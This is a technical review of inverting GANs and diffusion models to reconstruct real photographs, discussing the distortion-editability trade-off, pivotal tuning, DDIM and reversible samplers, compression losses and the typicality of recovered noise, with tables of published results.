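When the researchers repeated the search in a network with random weights, the results were much worse, so the 9,216 free numbers do not explain the good reconstructions on their own. The face model's training helps even when the image is of a car, presumably because its layers have learned to produce edges, colours and textures that are useful for many kinds of image. Training a generator on cars does not necessarily make it the best at reconstructing them. Generators trained on cars and cats gave poorer reconstructions than the face model, which Abdal and colleagues attribute to lower-quality training photographs.

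Morphing gives an idea of how a face model manages this. A morph blends two recovered codes in changing proportions and generates an image from each blend:

w = λw₁ + (1 − λ)w₂, with λ between 0 and 1

Morphing between two faces produced convincing intermediate faces, but morphing between two non-face images failed, even when both showed the same kind of object. When the objects were of different kinds, the outlines of human faces appeared halfway through the morph. Abdal and colleagues conjecture that the early layers still build a face-like structure and that the later layers "paint over" it until nobody can recognise it.

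In a second experiment, they kept the first nine vectors of one image's code and replaced the last nine with those of another image. Colours and textures transferred well, but non-face images lost their structure. This fits the conjecture, because replacing the last nine vectors would disrupt the structure if the later layers had been supplying it. The evidence consists of example images, and the researchers did not examine the early layers' activations directly.

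If the conjecture is right, someone who examines the early layers while the generator draws a car will find signs of a face. Her description of the activations will be accurate, but they result from the particular way the search found to produce the car, so she can't conclude that the model represents cars as faces. Abdal and colleagues conclude that any type of image can be embedded in W+, but that only the embedding of faces is "semantically meaningful".

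### The trade-off between distortion and editability

Even for faces, codes that reproduce a photograph more closely tend to be harder to edit. Tov and colleagues call this the distortion-editability trade-off, where distortion means the difference between a photograph and its reconstruction. In their best illustration, they took a car that StyleGAN had generated from a code in W, searched the extended space for a code that reproduced it, and found one whose output looked much the same. Identical edits gave good results when applied to the original code but produced cars with warped bodies when applied to the recovered one.

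Both cases used the same generator and edits, and nearly identical starting images, so the warping must come from the recovered code. This is a clear failure of premise 2. Pividori, Grinblat and Uzal (2019) found a similar problem in *Exploiting GAN Internal Capacity for High-Quality Reconstruction of Natural Images* when they searched in an inner layer of BigGAN. Without a penalty on unusual activations, the image degraded as soon as they shifted the recovered representation.

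Tov and colleagues argue that codes become easier to edit as they approach W. They built an encoder, e4e, that keeps its codes close to W by two means. To limit the differences between the 18 vectors, the encoder predicts one vector and 17 offsets from it:

E(x) = (w, w + Δ₁, …, w + Δ₁₇)

For the first 20,000 training steps, all the offsets are zero. The program then lets one more offset vary every 2,000 steps, and a penalty on their size keeps them small. The encoder can therefore learn the rough appearance of the image first and add finer details later.

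The other constraint is that each vector should be one that the mapping network might output. The distribution of such vectors has no known formula, so Tov and colleagues trained a small discriminator to tell the mapping network's vectors from the encoder's. The encoder is trained against the discriminator, as the generator is in a GAN.

They compared e4e with the same encoder trained without either constraint:

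| Measure | Without constraints | e4e |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS, faces (lower is closer) | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| LPIPS, cars | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| LPIPS, horses | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Spread among a code's vectors, faces | 324.76 | 20.18 |
| Distance from the true code, generated faces | 364.51 | 57.67 |
| Distance from the true code, generated cars | 316.14 | 39.85 |
| Preferred as more realistic after editing, faces | 14% | 86% |
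| Preferred as more realistic after editing, cars | 18% | 82% |
| Preferred as more realistic after editing, horses | 14% | 87% |

To measure distances from the true code, the researchers generated images from 5,000 random codes and encoded them again. Even on these generated images, the unconstrained encoder returned codes far from the originals. The constraints made reconstructions of faces and horses worse, but the LPIPS score for cars didn't change, so the loss in reconstruction quality from making codes more editable varies with the subject.

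The evidence on editing is weaker than the evidence on distance. On edited faces, the unconstrained encoder scored better on FID, while e4e scored better on another measure of the same type. Tov and colleagues reasonably prefer human judgement, which came from 87 people who chose the more realistic image from each pair. But realism is only part of editability, since an edit that changed nothing would leave a realistic image realistic.

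They also proposed a measure called latent editing consistency. They invert a photograph, edit the code and generate an image. They then invert that image, undo the edit and measure how far the resulting code is from the first one. The average distance fell from 54.67 to 22.32 for faces, and from 135.22 to 48.87 for cars. Some of this improvement may reflect scale, because an encoder that keeps its codes in a smaller region usually produces smaller distances.

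### Adapting the later layers to one photograph

The alternative is to leave the latent code alone and alter the generator. *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior* (Bau, Strobelt and colleagues, 2020) describes GANPaint, an editor that adds or removes objects such as trees and domes where the user paints. GANPaint changes the activations in an early layer of a Progressive GAN, and the resulting image must match the photograph outside the painted area.

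To achieve this match, the program leaves all but the last five layers untouched. It multiplies the activations that pass between those five by 1 + δᵢ, where δᵢ contains a separate number for each activation in layer i. A small network produces these adjustments, and the program trains it anew for every edit by minimising

|G′(zₑ) − x| outside the painted region + 0.1 · Σ‖δᵢ‖²

Here x is the photograph, zₑ is the edited code and G′ is the adapted generator. The second term discourages large adjustments. After 1,000 steps, which take less than 30 seconds, the average PSNR for unedited images is 30.6 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of 7 or 8 brightness levels out of 255. After 100 steps it is 24.6 decibels, or about 15 levels.

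Bau and colleagues also tried changing the weights of the later layers directly. They report that the generator then overfits, so small changes to the code produce unrealistic artefacts. In a test with 206 online raters and 20 edited images, raters preferred direct weight changes to the δ method in only 33.1% of choices. They preferred the unadapted generator to the δ method in 37.4% of choices, and Laplacian blending, a traditional way of pasting one image into another, in 47.2%.

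They defend the method by arguing that the early layers determine which objects appear and where, while the later layers supply edges and colours. If the early layers stay fixed, the adapted generator should therefore keep the original's semantic structure. This division comes from *GAN Dissection*, which measured it on samples from unmodified generators. The raters compared how realistic the edits looked, so their answers don't show whether the adapted layers still use the early activations as they did before adaptation.

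GANPaint's own examples suggest that this defence has limits. Some of the photographs contained cars and lampposts that the church generator omitted from its reconstructions, but the adapted generator had to match each photograph outside the painted region, including any cars. The early layers were unchanged and the original later layers drew no car from their activations, so the car must have come from the adjustments. The conjecture in *Image2StyleGAN* raises the same difficulty, because later layers that can paint a car over a face can make a picture whose content the early layers don't represent.

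The defence is more convincing for parts of the photograph that the original generator already reproduced roughly. If G generates a tower in the right place with the wrong brickwork, adjustments that correct the brickwork probably don't change the role of the early layers. A researcher could compare G(z) with the photograph region by region and discard any finding about objects that appear only after adaptation. She could also switch off the same units in both generators and see whether the same things disappear.

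### Pivotal tuning

In *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images*, Roich, Mokady and colleagues (2021) disagree with GANPaint's warning about changing weights. Their method finds the code in W that best reproduces the photograph, which they call the pivot. It then fixes the pivot and trains the generator's weights for 350 steps so that the pivot produces the photograph. They compare this to throwing a dart and then moving the board. The procedure takes less than three minutes.

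In the toy example, the pivot is 1.37, where the generator outputs (1.37, 1.87). Multiplying the first coordinate by 0.73 and the second by 1.07 changes the output to (1, 2). Adding 1 to the pivot then raises the second coordinate by 4.00, compared with 3.73 before the change, so the edit has approximately the same effect. The poor local minimum at −1 would be a much worse pivot because its output is (−1, 1), and the generator would have to reverse the sign of one coordinate and double the other. Roich and colleagues likewise found that starting from a random code or the average code gave much more distortion.

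They tested the method on 1,000 photographs of celebrities. A face-recognition network scored how well each reconstruction preserved the person's identity, and another program measured how far the head turned when they applied the same pose edit to each code:

| Method | LPIPS | Identity similarity | Head rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search in W | 0.40 | 0.80 | 15.0° |
| Search in W+ | 0.34 | 0.85 | 11.2° |
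| e4e | 0.40 | 0.75 | 14.6° |
| Pivotal tuning | 0.09 | 0.90 | 14.9° |

The first two rows show the trade-off in a directly measured edit. Codes in W+ preserve identity better than codes in W, but the head turns about a quarter less. Pivotal tuning gives by far the closest match and turns the head almost as far as codes in W do. This is good evidence that the altered generator still responds normally to one broad kind of edit. The GANPaint result came from a different generator and concerned whether painted objects blended into a scene, so it conflicts with this one less directly than it might seem to.

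Changing the weights also affects images from other codes. After tuning on 12 people at once, Roich and colleagues found artefacts and altered identities in images from random codes. They reduced the damage with a penalty that compares the original and tuned generators at codes a fixed distance from the pivot:

w_r = w_p + α · (w_z − w_p) / ‖w_z − w_p‖

Here w_p is the pivot, w_z is a random code from the mapping network and α is 30. The penalty grows with the difference between the two generators' images at w_r. With this penalty, images from random codes were almost identical before and after tuning. But the generator can still change close to the pivot, where a researcher studying the photograph would take her measurements.

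*Cycle Encoding of a StyleGAN Encoder for Improved Reconstruction and Editability* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2022) repeated the measurement with a different face-recognition network. The unaltered generator's image at the pivot had an identity similarity of 0.179 to the photograph, and tuning raised this to 0.845. The two networks' scores are not comparable, so 0.179 doesn't refute the 0.80 that Roich and colleagues report for W. But it does suggest that the original generator's image was hardly recognisable as the person in the photograph. Most of the likeness came from the changes to the weights, so a study of the code alone would miss it.

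The trade-off also appears in the choice of pivot. Roich and colleagues' example images show weaker edits when the pivot comes from W+ instead of W. Mao and colleagues measured this after tuning. An encoder whose training ended in W+ gave the highest identity similarity of their four variants, 0.875, but a pose edit turned the head by only 14.7 degrees. Their preferred encoder, which moves from W to W+ and back during training, scored 0.866, and the same edit turned the head by 22.2 degrees.

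They count the larger rotation as better editability, which makes sense for an editing tool. But someone who wants to apply a finding from samples to photographs needs the edit to turn the head in a photograph as far as it turns the head of a generated face, so turning it too far is also an error.

Feng, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Near Perfect GAN Inversion*, take adaptation further by resuming the GAN's ordinary training and mixing in steps that pull the generator's output towards the chosen photograph. Their average squared error on celebrity faces is 0.004, compared with 0.016 for the best competing method in their tests. The method also reproduces facial tattoos and scarification that were poorly represented in the training photographs or absent from them.

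Feng and colleagues present this as a gain for people who are underrepresented in the training data, which is true for photo editing. But the reconstruction would be misleading as a diagnosis of the original generator. The generator learned the tattoo from the photograph during adaptation, so the reconstruction can't show whether the generator could have drawn one before.

### Encoders since 2024

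Newer methods improve the trade-off but have not been shown to eliminate it. In *Revisiting Latent Space of GAN Inversion for Robust Real Image Editing* (2024), Katsumata, Vo and colleagues state that no existing latent space guarantees both good reconstruction and good editing. They propose combining two kinds of code. An intermediate feature map, the grid of activations that the early layers would normally compute, carries the coarse structure of the image. Each remaining layer receives a separate vector from Z.

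The program rescales each of these vectors to a length of √512, about 22.6, after every search step and every edit. A random code has roughly this length, so the rescaling avoids the pull towards zero in Creswell and Bharath's method. In Katsumata and colleagues' examples, faces still look natural after strong edits in random directions, while a competing method that uses the same kind of feature map with W+ produces damaged images.

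The feature map accounts for more than 90% of the improvement in reconstruction over a single code in Z. With the single code, the average squared error on celebrity photographs is 0.1211. Adding the feature map reduces it to 0.0235, and giving each remaining layer its own vector reduces it to 0.0165. A penalty keeps the feature map near an encoder's initial estimate, but the early layers may not be able to compute it. The vectors that look typical contribute least to the match, so premise 2 remains in doubt for most of the reconstructed content.

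*The Devil is in the Details* (2024) reports both excellent reconstruction and good editability, also with a large feature map. According to the paper, such a map makes editing worse because it can easily overfit to one image and leave the region where edits work. To counter this, the method adds a second network, the Feature Editor, which changes the feature map to carry out an edit. The editor's training examples come from a standard encoder that reconstructs photographs less accurately but produces codes that are easy to edit.

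The weaker encoder thus provides examples of what an edit should do, and the Feature Editor uses them to edit the more detailed reconstruction. This may give an excellent result for a user who wants to add a smile, but it makes it harder for a researcher to tell whether the generator's own smile direction works on the photograph, because the Feature Editor could be correcting an edit that would otherwise have failed. She would need to apply the edit without the Feature Editor and compare the results.

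*MambaStyle* (2025) tries to balance reconstruction quality and editability with a single, smaller encoder. It credits earlier methods with improving this trade-off but objects to the extra parameters and complexity they usually need. Chen and colleagues' 2025 survey still describes the two as goals that developers have to balance.

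## Why diffusion models reconstruct real images imperfectly

A GAN usually needs an enlarged code or altered weights to match a photograph closely. A diffusion model with a deterministic sampler should need neither, because in theory every image has a code that reproduces it exactly. Premise 1 would then hold for any photograph. In practice, the reconstruction often differs visibly from the original, partly because the program can only estimate the code and partly because most systems compress the image first.

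### A code for every image

As the steps of a deterministic sampler become smaller, the noisy image comes closer to following a continuous path. An ordinary differential equation, or ODE, describes the path:

dx/dt = v(x, t)

Here x is the noisy image and t runs from 0 at the finished image to 1 at pure noise. The velocity v, which the program computes from the network's output, gives the direction and speed at which x moves. If v varies smoothly enough with x, exactly one path passes through each point at each time. Following a path from t = 1 to t = 0 generates an image, and following it the other way recovers the noise, so every image then has exactly one code.

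Several recent text-to-image models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, are rectified flows, which learn the velocity directly. As *Free Lunch for Stabilizing Rectified Flow Inversion* (2026) explains, training connects a real image x₀ to random noise ε with a straight line, (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε, and teaches the network to predict the line's direction, ε − x₀. According to *SlerpFlow* (2026), inverting such a model and generating again would ideally lose nothing if the program follows the path precisely.

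A diffusion model's noise contains as many numbers as the image, so the dimension argument against GANs doesn't apply. But if a generator has a code for every image, then even a model of bedrooms has codes for a car and for television static. An exact match is therefore weak evidence of what the model has learned, as with the toy generator G⁺.

### Running the sampler backwards

A computer has to follow the path in finite steps. Each DDIM step uses the predicted noise to estimate the finished image, then mixes that estimate with the same predicted noise in the proportion for the next step. Written out, the step is

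xₜ₋₁ = mₜ · xₜ + nₜ · ε(xₜ, t)

with mₜ = √(αₜ₋₁/αₜ) and nₜ = √(1 − αₜ₋₁) − mₜ · √(1 − αₜ). Inversion starts from xₜ₋₁ and needs xₜ, so it rearranges the equation:

xₜ = (xₜ₋₁ − nₜ · ε(xₜ, t)) / mₜ

The unknown xₜ now appears on both sides, because the network needs it as input. DDIM inversion gives the network xₜ₋₁ instead, on the assumption that its prediction hardly changes from one step to the next:

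xₜ ≈ (xₜ₋₁ − nₜ · ε(xₜ₋₁, t)) / mₜ

The resulting errors accumulate. Suppose m = 1 and n = −0.1 at every step, and the network's output equals its input. Each denoising step then multiplies x by 0.9. The exact backward step would divide by 0.9, but DDIM inversion multiplies by 1.1, so one step in each direction multiplies x by 0.99. After 50 steps each way, a starting value of 1 comes back as 0.61. With 500 steps, each a tenth of the size, it comes back as 0.95. Smaller steps therefore reduce the error, but they require running the network ten times as often.

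### Solving for the unknown input

Another remedy is to keep the step size and solve the rearranged equation more accurately. Fixed-point iteration puts the first estimate of xₜ back into the right-hand side to compute a new one, then repeats. In the toy example, if xₜ₋₁ is 0.9, the correct xₜ is 1. DDIM inversion gives 0.99, a second pass gives 0.999 and a third gives 0.9999. The error shrinks tenfold with each pass because a change in xₜ changes the right-hand side by only a tenth as much. If the network's prediction changed more than ten times as fast, each pass would make the error larger.

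Real networks fall between these cases. In *An Iteration-Free Fixed-Point Estimator for Diffusion Inversion*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) inverted 4,498 photographs with Stable Diffusion XL in 50 steps. DDIM inversion achieved a PSNR of 31.19 decibels. One, two and three extra passes per step raised this to 33.06, 33.44 and 33.66, but a fourth lowered it to 33.61. Three extra passes also quadruple the network evaluations, from 50 to 200. In the examples, the best number of passes differed between photographs.

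The method of Chen, Song and colleagues avoids the extra passes. At each step, the network's noise prediction implies a prediction of the finished image. During inversion the finished image is already known, so the only unknown is the network's error in predicting it. The method assumes that this error is about the same as at the previous step, where the program can calculate it. Its reconstructions reach 33.48 decibels with 50 evaluations. The researchers tested whether neighbouring errors are similar on 1,000 images that the model had generated. They did not measure the errors directly on photographs, but the good reconstructions suggest that the assumption is useful there too.

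The equation can also have more than one solution, because a single large denoising step can take two different inputs to the same output, even though continuous paths never merge. *Root-Selecting Fixed-Point Inversion for Rectified Flows via Trajectory Straightness* (2026) found that approximate solutions that satisfy the equation about equally well at one step can lead to very different final reconstructions. Its method chooses the solution that gives a straighter path, because straighter paths tended to have lower reconstruction errors.

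### Text guidance

Text-to-image systems often exaggerate the effect of the prompt. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and another with an empty prompt, and the program combines them:

ε̃ = ε(empty) + w · (ε(prompt) − ε(empty))

With a guidance weight w of 1, the model uses only its prediction conditioned on the prompt. Editors commonly use a larger weight, such as 7.5, but this magnifies differences between the inversion path and the denoising path.

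Null-text optimisation compensates by adjusting the numbers that represent the empty prompt. It first runs DDIM inversion and saves the noisy image at every step. During denoising, it adjusts the numbers at each step until the next noisy image matches the saved one. Each step needs its own set of adjusted numbers, so for Stable Diffusion 1.5 the program must keep about 2.8 million extra numbers for each photograph, compared with 16,384 for the noise itself.

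Most of the code therefore consists of prompts that nobody could write in words and that the model never received in training. In this respect it resembles a W+ code. A researcher who found that a unit responds to the prompt in ordinary samples would have to check whether it responds the same way to these optimised prompts.

### Exactly reversible samplers

Some methods replace the sampler with one whose steps the program can undo exactly. EDICT keeps two copies of the noisy image, x and y, and uses each to update the other. Leaving out a step that keeps the copies close together, the update is

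xₜ₋₁ = mₜ · xₜ + nₜ · ε(yₜ, t)

yₜ₋₁ = mₜ · yₜ + nₜ · ε(xₜ₋₁, t)

To reverse the step, the program calculates yₜ from the known xₜ₋₁ using the second equation, then xₜ from yₜ using the first, so the network's input is always known. BELM instead uses a linear equation that relates three successive noisy images and the network's prediction at the middle one. Given any two neighbouring images, the program can solve for the third in either direction.

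EDICT's inversion is exactly reversible, but it can produce a code that the sampler would never start from. The code consists of two noise maps. Generation normally starts with two identical maps, while inverting a photograph can return two different ones. The reconstruction may still be accurate, because the equations guarantee that the inversion can be undone whether or not the code is typical.

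Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Bias Alignment for High-Fidelity Diffusion Inversion in Real-World Image Reconstruction*, compared these methods on 5,000 photographs, with 50 steps for every model. The scores are PSNR in decibels:

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM inversion | 14.10 | 14.80 | 16.04 |
| Null-text optimisation | 25.81 | 23.67 | 26.61 |
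| Fixed-point iteration | 26.59 | 26.83 | 31.60 |
| EDICT | 26.18 | 27.68 | 31.84 |
| BELM | 26.71 | 19.02 | 31.90 |
| Compression and decompression only | 26.75 | 30.09 | 32.28 |

BELM comes closest to the last row on two of the models but does badly on Stable Diffusion 2.1, so a reversible formula does not guarantee a good reconstruction when it is computed with rounded numbers and a real network.

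Text guidance is probably a major reason for DDIM inversion's very low scores. A variant that differs only in omitting guidance during denoising scored 24.00 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Chen, Liu and colleagues report a guidance weight of 1 for this comparison, but at that weight the empty prompt drops out of the formula, so neither the variant nor null-text optimisation could have improved on DDIM inversion. Some of the methods evidently ran with stronger guidance.

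Scores from different papers are not comparable either. Chen, Song and colleagues report 29.72 decibels for DDIM inversion with Stable Diffusion 1.4 on photographs from the same collection. That is more than twice the figure in the table. It also exceeds the table's limit for compression alone, even though both versions of Stable Diffusion use the same compression network.

### Inverting flow models

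Rectified flows have nearly straight paths, which should make large steps more accurate. Even so, *DirectEdit* (2026) reports that the usual procedure for inverting them is more sensitive to errors at single steps than DDIM inversion. An established remedy is to save the inversion path and return the reconstruction to it after every denoising step. This prevents errors from accumulating, but the reconstruction can then be accurate even if the recovered noise is wrong. The saved path supplies information about the photograph at every step, so the result no longer shows what the model would generate from the noise alone.

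Dai, Hayder and colleagues (2026), in *BiFM*, train the network to invert as well as generate. It learns the average velocity u over an interval of time, so that it can cross the interval in one step. A training penalty encourages the outward and return journeys to cancel:

u(xₜ, t, t′) ≈ −u(xₜ′, t′, t)

After fine-tuning with this method, Stable Diffusion 3 reconstructed images from PIE-Bench, an image-editing benchmark, in 50 steps. The average PSNR was 30.32 decibels, compared with 28.26 for RF-Solver, an inversion method designed for flow models, and 17.76 for DDIM inversion.

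The fine-tuned network is no longer the original generator, so a good reconstruction doesn't satisfy premise 3 for Stable Diffusion 3. The problem is smaller than with pivotal tuning, because Dai and colleagues alter the generator only once. A researcher could repeat her measurements on samples from the fine-tuned network and apply the results to photographs she inverts with it.

### What compression loses

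Stable Diffusion uses an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that compresses an image into a small grid of numbers and a decoder that turns the denoised grid back into pixels. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels, version 1.5 reduces 786,432 colour values to 16,384 numbers, one for every 48.

In theory every compressed grid has a noise code, but almost no photograph has an exact one, however accurately the program follows the ODE. The decoder that turns grids into images has far fewer inputs than outputs, so its range has measure zero, like a GAN's.

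The last row of the table above shows this loss, measured by encoding and decoding the photographs without any diffusion in between. The typical error is about 12 brightness levels out of 255 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and about 6 for Stable Diffusion XL. The error is larger for images with rich textures or written text. On both models, the better inversion methods come within a decibel of this row, so compression accounts for most of their remaining error.

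Chen, Liu and colleagues' method exceeds the row they call an upper bound. The encoder produces a grid in a single pass, and as with the GAN encoders, that grid may not be the best one for the photograph. Their method therefore searches for a better one, which raises the PSNR for Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 26.65 to 28.12 decibels. Searching only for the best pixel match gives 29.16, but the LPIPS distance roughly doubles, from 0.055 to 0.106, because fine texture disappears.

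A search that ignores the diffusion model can also move the grid away from the kind the model works with, which may severely distort the reconstruction. One safeguard is to add a penalty when a short inversion followed by denoising fails to return the same grid.

### How a generator magnifies errors

Numerical errors are usually small, but some reconstructions fail badly. *Instability in Diffusion ODEs* (2025) attributes these failures to the generator, which can turn a small error in the noise into a large error in the image.

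The argument starts from the fact that the generator conserves probability. If a small region of noise contains one millionth of the probability, the images generated from it also contain one millionth. Random noise is spread fairly evenly over the region where it normally falls. Generated images are concentrated in scattered clusters, with almost nothing between them. To fill the space between clusters, the generator has to spread a little noise over a large volume, so neighbouring noise codes end up far apart. For an image x with code z, the stretching factors in all n directions multiply to

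γ(z) / p(x)

where γ is the probability density of the noise and p is the density of generated images. The lower the density of generated images around x, the greater the stretching.

A case with one dimension shows the size of the effect. Let the generator's output be an equal mixture of two normal distributions, centred at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. Paths cannot cross, so they keep their order, and the noise value with 75% of the probability below it produces the output with 75% below it. The formula then gives the slope of the map from noise to output:

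| Output x | Noise z | Noise density γ(z) | Output density p(x) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.399 | 0.0051 | 78 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.318 | 0.665 | 0.48 |

At x = 1, the middle of a cluster, the generator halves a small error in the noise. At x = 0, between the clusters, it multiplies a very small error by 78. An error of 0.01 changes an output of 1 by about 0.005, but changes an output of 0 by about 0.28. (The slope alone would predict 0.78, but it falls quickly as the output approaches a cluster.)

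How much this matters depends on where the real inputs lie. Only 0.6% of this generator's own samples fall within 0.25 of zero. Large errors would be equally rare for real inputs if they had the same distribution, but if they were spread evenly between −1 and 1, 25% would fall in that range. The instability argument therefore needs evidence that photographs lie in regions where the generator rarely produces samples.

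To study part of this problem, *Instability in Diffusion ODEs* inverted 100 photographs with Stable Diffusion 3.5, using 500 steps in each direction to keep numerical errors small. It then slightly disturbed each recovered noise code, regenerated the image and divided the change in the output by the size of the disturbance. Photographs with higher ratios tended to have larger reconstruction errors. The relationship also appeared with a more accurate numerical method, in two sizes of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and in FLUX.

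The experiments support the claim that stretching and reconstruction errors go together. They are weaker evidence that stretching causes the errors, because a complicated photograph might be both hard to invert and sensitive to disturbance. A theorem in the paper connects stretching to error, but it proves only that an upper bound on the error becomes large, and the error itself could still be small. The experiments also don't compare photographs with generated images, so they don't show that photographs undergo more stretching.

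### The limit theorem and its assumptions

The paper shows theoretically that, under its assumptions, the probability that a real image's average stretching factor exceeds any fixed number approaches 1 as the number of pixels grows without limit. The average is a geometric mean over all directions.

If each pixel value lies between 0 and 1, all possible images form a cube with one dimension per value. The result depends on the theorem's assumption that real images have a density of at least some positive constant C₀ everywhere in this cube. The paper's reason is that every arrangement of pixels is a possible image, however unlikely. But the assumption is stronger than that. Because the cube has a volume of 1, a fraction C₀ of real images would have to consist of independent random pixels, which look like television static.

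The proof first shows that, as the number of pixels grows, the regions where the generator's density is not extremely low occupy a share of the cube that shrinks to zero. These regions surround the training images. To conclude that real images almost never fall in them, the proof also assumes that the density of real images there is at most a bounded multiple of C₀.

In a photograph of a clear sky, neighbouring pixels are almost equal. Two pixel values drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1 differ by less than 0.1 with probability 0.19, so the probability that 1,000 separate pairs all do so is 0.19¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁷²¹. If the density of real images near the training images could exceed its minimum only by a limited multiple, clear skies like those in the training set would practically never occur among real images. Photographs and generated images both occupy a vanishing share of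 the cube of possible pixel values, but this is little evidence of how far apart they are.

The theorem also makes restrictive assumptions about the generator. It assumes that the generator's outputs lie in small, separate neighbourhoods around a fixed number of training images, which is closer to memorising those images than to producing new scenes. Stable Diffusion 3.5 also denoises compressed grids, whose values are not limited to the theorem's cube.

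An earlier theorem in the same paper shows, without these assumptions, that stretching is likely if the generator's density at real images is usually low enough and their noise codes are not unusually long. This is a sound reason to expect trouble with photographs that are very unlike a model's samples. The limit theorem does not establish how often ordinary photographs meet this condition, so that has to be measured.

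### Telling samples from photographs

If photographs are harder to reconstruct than samples, the reconstruction error should show which images a model generated. The StyleGAN2 projection test uses this idea, and *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2023) applied it to diffusion models. The method inverts an image with DDIM, generates it again and records the difference at every pixel. The paper reports that a classifier trained on these difference images had an average accuracy of 99.9% on bedroom images from eight diffusion models.

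Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024) could not reproduce this success in *AEROBLADE*. When they ran the published detector on their own images, it labelled almost everything as generated. Its average precision was between 0.46 and 0.51, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.5 with equal numbers of real and generated images. After examining the code and data, they suspected that Wang and colleagues had saved the difference images for photographs as JPEG files, which discard detail, and those for generated images as PNG files, which don't. The classifier could then have learned to recognise JPEG compression.

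One of the original results fits this suspicion. The detector also recognised StyleGAN images with 99.9% accuracy, although its training data included none. A diffusion model has no obvious reason to reconstruct a GAN's images better than photographs, but a difference in file format would let the detector tell them apart just as easily.

Later detectors use reconstruction error in other ways. *FIRE* (2024) looks at the frequency bands that are hardest to reconstruct. Ricker and colleagues leave out the diffusion process and measure the LPIPS distance between each image and its autoencoder reconstruction, without training a classifier. Their method had an average precision of 0.992 on images from seven text-to-image systems. Complex areas of photographs had much larger errors than equally complex areas of generated images, while plain areas were easy to reconstruct in both.

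The file format could also matter, because photographs from the web have often gone through JPEG compression. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the result depends on which autoencoder reconstructs the images. For images from Stable Diffusion 1.1, average precision was 0.992 with the matching autoencoder, 0.716 with Stable Diffusion 2's, and 0.543 with that of another system, Kandinsky. A difference in format alone should have helped all three. The matching decoder produced the Stable Diffusion 1.1 images, so they lie in its range, while most photographs don't.

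Ricker and colleagues also added the diffusion process back, using DDIM inversion and denoising in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1. One or two steps made little difference, but detection became noticeably worse with more. Diffusion seems to have added error to both photographs and generated samples, partly hiding the difference due to compression. If instability affected photographs much more than samples, more steps should have widened the gap between them. The test used plain DDIM inversion on older models, so a more accurate method might still reveal a gap in the diffusion process itself.

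## Whether the recovered noise is the right noise

A diffusion model can often reconstruct a photograph almost as well as its compression network allows, which largely satisfies premise 1. Premise 2 requires the code to lie in the region where the researcher established her finding. If she worked with samples, that region is random noise. The recovered noise should therefore look random and, if the model generated the image, match the noise that the image came from.

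### What makes a code typical

Each sample starts from a code made of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). In a typical code, the values follow the bell curve and no value helps to predict another. Since each squared value averages 1, the squared length (the sum of the squared values) should be close to n. For the 16,384 numbers in a Stable Diffusion 1.5 code, the length is almost always between 126 and 130.

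High probability density is a poor test of whether a noise vector is typical, as the example of the zero vector showed for Creswell and Bharath's penalty. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) calls the region where nearly all samples fall the "typical set".

A recovered code can also have the right length without being the right noise. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, give the example of a code that repeats two values, a and b, with a² + b² = 2. Its squared length is exactly n, the number of values in the code, but the first two values determine the rest. A test for correlation between values two places apart detects the repetition.

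Tests that ignore the position of each value also miss visible patterns. *Inverse-and-Edit* (2025) rescales a compressed image of a bicycle to pass a test of its channel statistics perfectly. The bicycle is still faintly visible, and broad variations across the compressed image carry 16.9 times as much energy as they would in random noise. The codes from the encoder in *OSVE* (2026), a video-editing method, have normally distributed values but still show the layout of the source image.

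Such departures matter because the denoising network was trained to start from typical noise. *StressDream* (2026), which steers video models by optimising their starting noise, reports that noise outside the typical set can produce blurred people, or people who turn into vehicles, even when the noise has high probability density.

### An exact code that sampling never uses

Suppose a model generates a single number and was trained on data with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. An ideal deterministic sampler turns noise z into the output G(z) = 0.1z, so inversion divides by 0.1. For the input x = 1, inversion returns z = 10, the only value that reconstructs the input exactly. But a random draw of z lies 10 or more from zero with a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻²³, so in practice the model never generates a sample from this value.

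A real network has to learn this mapping, and training barely constrains it at z = 10. Its output might rise by 0.1 per unit of noise for all the codes that occur in sampling, and by 0.2 per unit further out. A researcher who had measured the effect on samples would then underestimate it by half for this input.

The example also shows why a small error in the image can accompany a large error in the recovered noise. The generator shrinks differences tenfold, so noise that is wrong by 0.5 changes the image by only 0.05. Inversion reverses this, so an error of 0.05 at the start of inversion, near the finished image, grows to 0.5 in the noise.

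### Comparing recovered and original noise

Zeng and colleagues measured both kinds of error. They drew random noise, generated an image from it with DDIM, inverted the image and compared the recovered noise with the original. They did this without text prompts, using three models that generate celebrity faces, bedrooms and churches.

Their latent error is the mean squared difference between the recovered and original noise. A map of zeros would score about 1, and unrelated random noise about 2. The reconstruction error compares the two images in the same way. For the third measure, self-interpolation, they generated an image from the noise halfway between the original and recovered noise (along an arc, not a straight line) and compared it with the original image. If the original and recovered noise are close together, the two images should be nearly the same.

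| Images and method | Latent error | Reconstruction error | Self-interpolation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, DDIM inversion | 0.795 | 0.02943 | 0.450 |
| Faces, fixed-point iteration | 0.879 | 0.00002 | 1.304 |
| Faces, hybrid method | 0.239 | 0.00002 | 0.139 |
| Bedrooms, DDIM inversion | 0.600 | 0.01977 | 0.369 |
| Bedrooms, fixed-point iteration | 0.151 | 0.00012 | 0.118 |
| Bedrooms, hybrid method | 0.092 | 0.00010 | 0.061 |
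| Churches, DDIM inversion | 0.708 | 0.03104 | 0.401 |
| Churches, fixed-point iteration | 0.380 | 0.00018 | 0.335 |
| Churches, hybrid method | 0.244 | 0.00019 | 0.182 |

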